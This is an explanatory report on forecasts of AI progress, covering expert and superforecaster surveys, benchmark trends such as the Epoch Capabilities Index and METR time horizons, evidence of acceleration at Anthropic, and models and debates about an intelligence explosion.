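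Economists made up 57% of the main expert sample and 23% of LEAP's, and LEAP's members answered later on average. But the median of 20% is close enough to the original estimate of 23% to suggest that many LEAP members had given their own probability the first time.

### How slow is the slow scenario?

Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slowest scenario included robots that load dishwashers and AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs. Bouchard described this as AGI or close to it. Respondents who are offered this as the lowest option may treat it as a minimum and adjust upwards. Bouchard wanted the lowest option to be a scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only a little before 2031.

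Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. In an earlier survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. One LEAP author, replying in a personal capacity, said this problem is particular to very small probabilities. That seems right, and it is hard to imagine nearly as large an effect when there are three options and each attracts a sizeable share. A smaller effect is still possible, but detecting it would require asking more than one version of the question.

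The LEAP author also argued that "best matching" already covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that the panellists could understand this. But people can be anchored by an option even when they understand it. A better reply was that people disagree about where AI stands today. Some had told the Institute that the slow scenario had already come true, so to them the option Bouchard found wildly optimistic meant no further progress.

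Both sides have a point, because the scenario combines easy and hard achievements. The software part no longer looks remote. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, and its 50% horizon is longer. Robots are further behind. Bouchard cites a Metaculus forecast that a reliable, general household robot would not arrive until mid-2032. The "slow" scenario requires only a slow machine that needs help in some homes, but the forecast still makes that requirement look less like a safe minimum.

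LEAP's 28% for slow progress includes both people who expect AI to be a capable assistant in 2030 and people who expect it to hardly improve. It therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance of a stall, whatever the size of the anchoring effect.

### A threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked much more directly about the shape of progress. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that automated AI research would triple the pace of progress.

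The study measured the pace by effective compute. The increase in effective compute from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which the older model's team would have to multiply its computing power to match the newer model without changing its algorithms. The team would have about three months to adapt to the added computing power. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms halved the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rose fourfold.

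Progress counts as three times faster if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which amounts to a millionfold increase over six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. That would clearly be an upward disruption, though a milder one than the tenfold speed-up in ESPAI's questions.

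The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought the most likely source was better post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on large amounts of data.

METR then asked how certain test results would change these forecasts. For the superforecasters, the most informative result would be AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

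| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no test result assumed | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate and the experts hardly changed theirs, which nearly closed the gap between them. METR concluded that such a result would settle most of the disagreement. The experts' response is odd, though, because a forecast should stay the same only if the forecaster already expected the result or thinks it reveals little about acceleration. In contrast, the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

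Many participants already expected AI to beat people by 2027 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks that take about a day, so neither group would learn much if it did. If they are right, the evidence that could change minds about an explosion has to come from long projects, which are slow and expensive to test.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration, or even a tenfold one. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical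 limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

These numbers come from 18 participants, so they are suggestive at best, and one person changing their answer could move a median. METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, that the experts weren't representative of the field, and that some participants may have understood the definitions differently.

### AI research and longer tasks

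LEAP's fourth survey wave, in November and December 2025, covered measurable signs of the same feedback loop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

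The panel also forecast the leading AI companies' valuation per employee, which might rise sharply if AI took over most of their research and let them grow without hiring. The median expert expected no such sharp rise, forecasting an increase from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year at first and 5% later. The measure also reflects investor sentiment, and some panellists attributed the high valuations to a bubble.

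The same experts gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, a hundred times the figure they predicted for the leading AI companies. They apparently expect AI to make a few tiny firms extraordinarily productive well before it has a similar effect on large ones.

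Physical expansion also looks steady in their forecasts. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. The 2030 figure is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists were asked when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions the question, but the published highlights omit the results. The highlights include forecasts of METR's time horizon and of when AGI will arrive, for which the expert median is 2050 under a demanding definition.

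At the start of the wave, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon only in 2030, which implies a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling every ten to twenty months after 2026.

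Taken at face value, these answers imply a slowdown, and a sharp one for the experts. The medians come from separate questions, so no single person necessarily holds both views. People may also be more willing to extend a trend for eight months than for four years. Still, the experts' forecasts for later years fall far below a simple extension of their own numbers for 2026, and anyone who reads them as predicting smooth progress has to explain that gap.

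### Growth under each scenario

Karger and colleagues asked how fast the American economy would grow in each of the three scenarios and with no scenario assumed. Their final sample contained 69 economists and 52 other experts from AI companies and policy organisations. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy.

| Scenario | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2025–29 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
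|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| None assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists expected growth close to the 2.4% of the previous five years. Their forecast was higher than most official and private forecasts for the same period, which were around 2%. Even their rapid-scenario forecast was below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and far below the 19% a year of Christiano's "slow" takeoff.

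So most of these economists can imagine AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 while the economy stays within its historical range. Their most common reason was that new technologies take time to affect productivity, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself reduce growth by putting people out of work or causing unrest.

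They were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the others. The median economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7% a year, and a few experts predicted more than 10%.

The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, but raising it would make little difference to their overall forecast. If it were 50%, with the rest divided between the other scenarios in the same proportions as before, their figures would give average growth of about 2.8% for 2025–29 instead of 2.5%. Different assumptions about how such AI affects the economy would change the forecast much more.

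Karger and colleagues also found that, among all their experts, differences over the economic effects of highly capable AI explained more of the disagreement than differences over how soon such AI would arrive. In the earlier METR pilot, two groups similarly came to agree roughly on the chance of acceleration but not on its consequences.

Selection could affect these results even more than it affects ESPAI's. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 121 (2.5%) were in the final sample. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The economists who finished it were younger and less often cited than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for the unknown opinions of experts who didn't take part.

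Forecasts also differ by profession. When LEAP's members answered the abridged version in February 2026, the median economist expected growth of 3.0% a year for 2025–29 under rapid progress, while the median computer scientist expected 5.0%. A quarter of the computer scientists predicted more than 9%.

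## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

AI progress sped up in 2024 and then kept a fairly steady pace for about two years, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Internal Anthropic data suggest that progress has sped up again since late 2025, but the public record doesn't yet confirm this. Scores on individual tests have changed far more abruptly, but a steady rise in ability can cause that.

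### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, the group behind ESPAI, has searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps. It measures the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a vehicle speed record has been rising by 2 km/h a year and a new design raises it by 250 km/h, the jump counts as 125 years of progress.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, searched 37 technological trends and reported ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five worth between ten and a hundred years. An early list of large jumps included high-temperature superconductors and the first nuclear weapons. Discover magazine reported that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years, a figure that is so large partly because explosives had improved slowly before.

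Even if each of the ten large jumps belonged to a different trend, only about a quarter of the trends would have had one. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump.

The study gives some support to people who expect AI to advance without sudden jumps, but jumps are the only kind of disruption it covers. If progress doubled its pace and stayed at the new rate, there would be no jump, but forecasts based on the old trend would fall further behind every year. The method also needs a long earlier trend for comparison, and Epoch AI's data on language models go back only to 2022.

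### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about jumps in AI concerned jumps in ability as models get larger, rather than jumps over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If tests on small models gave no sign of these abilities, any larger model might have abilities that no one expected.

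Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve smoothly with scale. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, the model is equally likely to get each digit right, and only a perfect answer earns a mark.

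| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves in equal steps, but anyone who sees only the right-hand column will think it learned the task near the end.

Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this objection. They scored three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, using measures that give partial credit. The jumps remained under every measure, so strict marking can't be the whole explanation, at least for those tasks.

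Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected to one of the finer measures, the Brier score. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that always gives option A 40% and the others 20% averages 0.78, while one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is better, although neither model's probabilities depend on the questions. A smooth curve can therefore include gains that have nothing to do with the task.

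Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size, where training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured on a continuous scale. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues instead explained the abilities as a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

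Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises continuously on a finer one. The jump is real for someone who needs every digit of a ten-digit answer to be right. The finer measure is more useful for forecasting, because it can show improvement while the pass rate is still close to zero. Even if an ability truly jumps at a certain model size, it jumps over time only if developers pass that size between one release and the next.

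### Why test scores leap

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments, all of which people can solve, rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, when the best model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9% for the same model on the same test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* traces the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize measured about 63% with its standard harness and 99% with a new one that was adapted to OpenAI and used its features for managing which information stays available to the model. Nearly 37 points therefore came from the harness, and only the lower figure is comparable with the score from March.

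The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is still very large, but it could have happened without a sudden gain in ability. For example, a model's odds of success on a hypothetical test might start at 1 to 200 and triple every month.

| Month | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% | – |
| 1 | 3 to 200 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 200 | 4.3% | 3 |
| 3 | 27 to 200 | 11.9% | 8 |
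| 4 | 81 to 200 | 28.8% | 17 |
| 5 | 243 to 200 | 54.9% | 26 |
| 6 | 729 to 200 | 78.5% | 24 |
| 7 | 2,187 to 200 | 91.6% | 13 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 200 | 97.0% | 5 |

The odds follow the same rule throughout, but the score barely changes for two months, rises quickly, and then levels off, forming an S-curve. The real ARC-AGI-3 scores, converted to odds, come close to this series. They roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. There are only three readings, from two companies, so the match could be luck. An average over many different problems also doesn't translate neatly into odds. Nobody could have predicted this curve in March, because the test was new and had no earlier trend.

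FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, followed a similar course. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and the company's Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of that rise may be due to Epoch AI correcting many faulty problems in June. OpenAI then reported 98% for Astra. Only 12 more points were possible after Claude Fable 5's score, so Astra's smaller gain of 10 points does not show that progress slowed.

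### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gets around these ceilings by combining many tests. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Because some models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, it can also compare models that were tested on different ones. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, notes that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

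The table uses scores published by Epoch AI for models that held the record when they came out. The yearly rates are calculated from those scores.

| From | To | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 15.1 | 22 |
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 15 |

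GPT-4 was a large advance over its predecessor, and hardly any model beat it over the next thirteen months. Someone looking at these scores in April 2024 could have reported that progress had stalled. Eight months later, the same person would have reported a sharp acceleration. The scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 is about 121 to 130), so the rates for short periods are rough.

The pattern is clearer over longer periods. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 afterwards, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Aigazine, an AI news site. A later Epoch AI analysis begins in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

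Epoch AI also tested for acceleration on four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and found it in three. The data fitted a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before, though the new growth rate remains uncertain. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record from 130 to 136.6 in September 2024, a one-off jump equal to about ten months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate jump is ten years of progress. The change of pace mattered more. Had the earlier rate of 8.1 points a year continued from April 2024, the record would have been about 147 in September 2026. The actual record was 166, held by Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

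A line that starts at o1-mini and rises by 14 points a year reaches 164 by the same date, although Epoch AI chose that slope when it already had most of the later scores. On this measure, the path was disrupted in 2024 and then smooth for roughly two years.

Averaging accounts for some of that smoothness. Many S-curves that rise at different times can add up to a nearly straight line, and progress in one field can hide a lag in another. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

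### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR originally found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found broadly similar rates on nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. In January 2026, METR published a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which the doubling time depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

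| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 hours |

Perfectly exponential growth would give the same doubling time from every starting date. The shorter times for later starts suggest that growth sped up, which agrees with the ECI. But a later start also leaves fewer models, so one unusually strong model can skew the trend. A correction in March 2026 cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress at the fastest of these rates. Globaia's version, with data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onwards, almost the same as the January estimate.

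Since then, the measure has been of little use for the strongest models. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails about half the time, and it has very few of those left. The record was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Globaia's chart still ended in April, so it can't show whether growth sped up or slowed over the summer.

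### A second change of pace?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models, to look for a further acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was exactly 15, the interval corresponds to a later rate of about 22 to 42 points a year.

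The result depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi acknowledges that a sceptic looking only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos and no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this interpretation. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the evidence for a lasting change is very recent.

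Adding other companies' models reduces the increase to 1.4 times. According to Globaia's summary, METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic may have been behind the leading models in 2025, in which case part of its rapid rise was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. Epoch AI's scores offer some support for the first explanation. Anthropic's best model was three points below the record at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record.

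METR also drew on interviews and other internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thinks AI's own contribution to research explains most of the current increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, gives two reasons why the estimate may be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't assess it.

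The public index also produced a high reading in November 2026, when Globaia's copy of the ECI showed a record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Had the index risen 14 points a year since GPT-5, the record would have been just under 168. It actually rose about 19 points a year, which doesn't look like a break when compared with the almost 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Later revisions can't change the earlier rate, because those two models anchor the scale. But that period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so its rate may overstate the usual pace.

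The public record therefore supports one change in the pace of progress, in 2024. The evidence for a second comes mainly from a single company, and one high score can't establish it for the whole field. Even if the second change is real, the data fit both a single step to a faster pace and a feedback loop that will make progress faster still, according to Globaia. Several more generations of models would help show whether the new pace holds, as it would after a single step, or keeps rising, as it would in a feedback loop.

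Past scores are a poor guide to when the pace of progress will change again. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with a new kind of model. The record score had barely risen in the year before, and nothing in that year's scores suggested that progress was about to speed up. Another new method could speed it up again, and progress could slow with just as little warning if a current method stops producing gains. The measures are also weak evidence about progress on work whose results are hard to check, which could have been slower all along.

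## Why do specialists expect acceleration, steady progress or a stall?

People who expect AI progress to accelerate think AI will soon do most AI research, and that the extra labour will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. People who expect steadier change think AI's abilities improve in small steps, or that society is slow to use them. People who expect a stall think current methods will stop producing improvements, or that chips, electricity or money will run short. AI did far more of the research at leading companies in 2026 than a year earlier, but the most detailed public estimate suggests that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

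### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company uses its best model for AI research. The research produces better software, meaning training methods, data and code that achieve the same results with less computing power. The company can then use its chips to run more copies of the model or train a more capable one, and these models do the next round of research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

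Each improvement enlarges the workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. A number called r expresses the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose AI supplies all the research labour, and the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. If r is 1.5, total research must grow by a factor of about 1.59 for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much work as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes only about 79% as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes about 9.5. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much work as the one before, so even with twice the workforce, a 12-month doubling is followed by one of about 16 months. In general, each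 doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 (months) | r = 1 (months) | r = 1.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16.2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 21.7 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 4th | 29.3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 39.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 6th | 53.0 | 12 | 3.8 |
| Total for a 64-fold gain | 14.3 years | 6 years | 3.6 years |

If r is 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing, whereas at 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into five years. No real system could do that. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 once software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

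The value of r determines whether an acceleration lasts, but progress could also jump when AI first takes over the research, because the workforce would be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use none of those chips to serve customers. But even a tiny fraction of 20 million would exceed the few thousand people who now do this research at the leading companies. If r were below 1, progress would speed up at first and then slow down.

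### Estimates of r

The main published estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the pair's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data for those areas are also compatible with a loop that fades.

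Chan and colleagues then estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. In their model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of current progress would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on a second number, which measures how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at once. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, so doubling the workforce makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, since Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce doubled the speed of discovery, as in the table above, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months. If doubling the workforce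 raised the speed by 40%, the same acceleration would take more than three and a half years, and governments would have much longer to respond.

Historical estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Companies' computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers, and their result depends on which neighbouring fields they included.

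*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to counting researchers at all, because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. More efficiency is like having more researchers, and it doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do.

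That objection weakens the case for an explosion driven by huge numbers of mediocre AI researchers, but it could strengthen the case for one driven by better ones. Chan and colleagues point out that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one exceptional researcher, a gain in ability may be worth more than the standard model assumes.

### Computing power and slow experiments

The simple model leaves out scarce computing power and slow experiments. Suppose a research project takes eight weeks of coding and analysis and two weeks of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI cuts the coding and analysis to nothing, the project still takes two weeks instead of ten, so research can become at most five times as fast, however many AI researchers the company has.

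Better software might also reduce the computing power that experiments need. But if researchers can learn what works in the largest models only by running large experiments, the experiments must grow with the models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion in that case. If small experiments are enough, it might. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, but nobody outside the companies knows how reliable this is at the largest scales. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

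Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly each generation can produce the next. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much progress this would allow. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses how the time between rounds of research could change the course of an intelligence explosion.

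Compute was also the limit researchers mentioned most often in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, coming up in 11 of the 25 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen interviewees separated having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. AI trained on typical research might learn to produce more mediocre ideas.

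Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often named major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail, and one said this had shaped views inside the labs. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Both groups have professional reasons for their views, so we can't settle the technical question by relying on either group's confidence.

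### *AI 2027* and Davidson's forecasts

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues, made one of the first detailed models of takeoff. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he assumed that current methods would automate all cognitive work if developers had enough effective compute, and estimated how quickly higher spending, better chips and better algorithms would provide it. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one.

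In this model, AI progress speeds up before AI can do everything, because systems that automate part of the research help produce systems that automate more of it. The weak point is the assumption that current methods would suffice with enough compute. Critics who think those methods lack some necessary ability would reject the result even if they accepted the feedback loop.

In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much software improvements alone could speed up AI progress. They gave a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

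*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, tells a similar story through an invented company. By 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just part of the research and the company still needs computing power for experiments.

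The larger acceleration comes from the next model, which is better than any human at both research and coding. It chooses better experiments, so the company learns more from the same chips, and algorithms improve about 50 times as fast. The forecast therefore depends less on the number of AI workers than on whether AI can develop research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected this ability to be the hardest to automate.

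### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled in two, so annual economic growth would rise to about 9%, then 19%, then 41%, and finally 100%.

His main argument is that a slightly worse AI will exist before any very powerful one. If the powerful system could double the economy in a year, the slightly worse one should already be very valuable, so companies would have strong reasons to build and use it. A sudden jump would require everyone to have missed an enormously profitable improvement until one group found it. Such oversights become less likely as more people and money enter the field.

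Yudkowsky disagreed in a long exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published in 2021. One of his main examples was human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans alone built a technological civilisation. He argued that a modest further change in a mind can therefore have an enormous effect once it crosses some threshold.

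Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology. Their inability to build a civilisation is therefore weak evidence of what slightly weaker minds could do if someone deliberately trained them for useful work. AI developers do train their models this way, and their investors expect each model to earn money.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economic statistics would provide much warning. Laws, habits and slow-moving industries could prevent early AI from greatly increasing output, while a later system could become dangerous before it was widely used in the economy. Christiano's test, which treats economic growth as a measure of AI's abilities, could then fail even if those abilities had improved gradually.

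Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their predictions for the next few years were fairly similar. They did disagree about the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano put below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. But this is only weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, because both had thought the result unlikely and it can also happen on a gradual path.

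### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower transformation than Christiano does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the invention of AI methods and products from their adoption and effects. They think adoption and its effects may take decades because both depend on people, organisations and laws.

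They argue that high-stakes uses will develop especially slowly, because a hospital or an airline can't learn by making mistakes as freely as a software company can. AI also needs unwritten knowledge that it can acquire only through use. Benchmarks miss much of this. Passing a bar exam shows that an AI knows the law, but much of a lawyer's work is hard to turn into an exam.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as a forecast of AI's social effects. It gives less reason to expect steady progress inside AI companies, which have already adopted the technology, have few safety rules for coding and can measure many of their results quickly. They reply that a field can produce many more papers without making faster progress, particularly if everyone pursues the same popular ideas.

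Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI can't become good at solving problems without access to them, and that many problems exist only in the physical world and take time to work through. Automated research could therefore produce a system that is excellent at AI research but not at running a factory or treating patients. General superintelligence would have to wait for slow and expensive deployment.

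The division between digital and physical problems may not hold completely, because a model could pick up general methods in coding and mathematics that help elsewhere. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. They say it could spread if a narrow system discovered how to learn from very few examples, because its successors could then improve quickly at other work.

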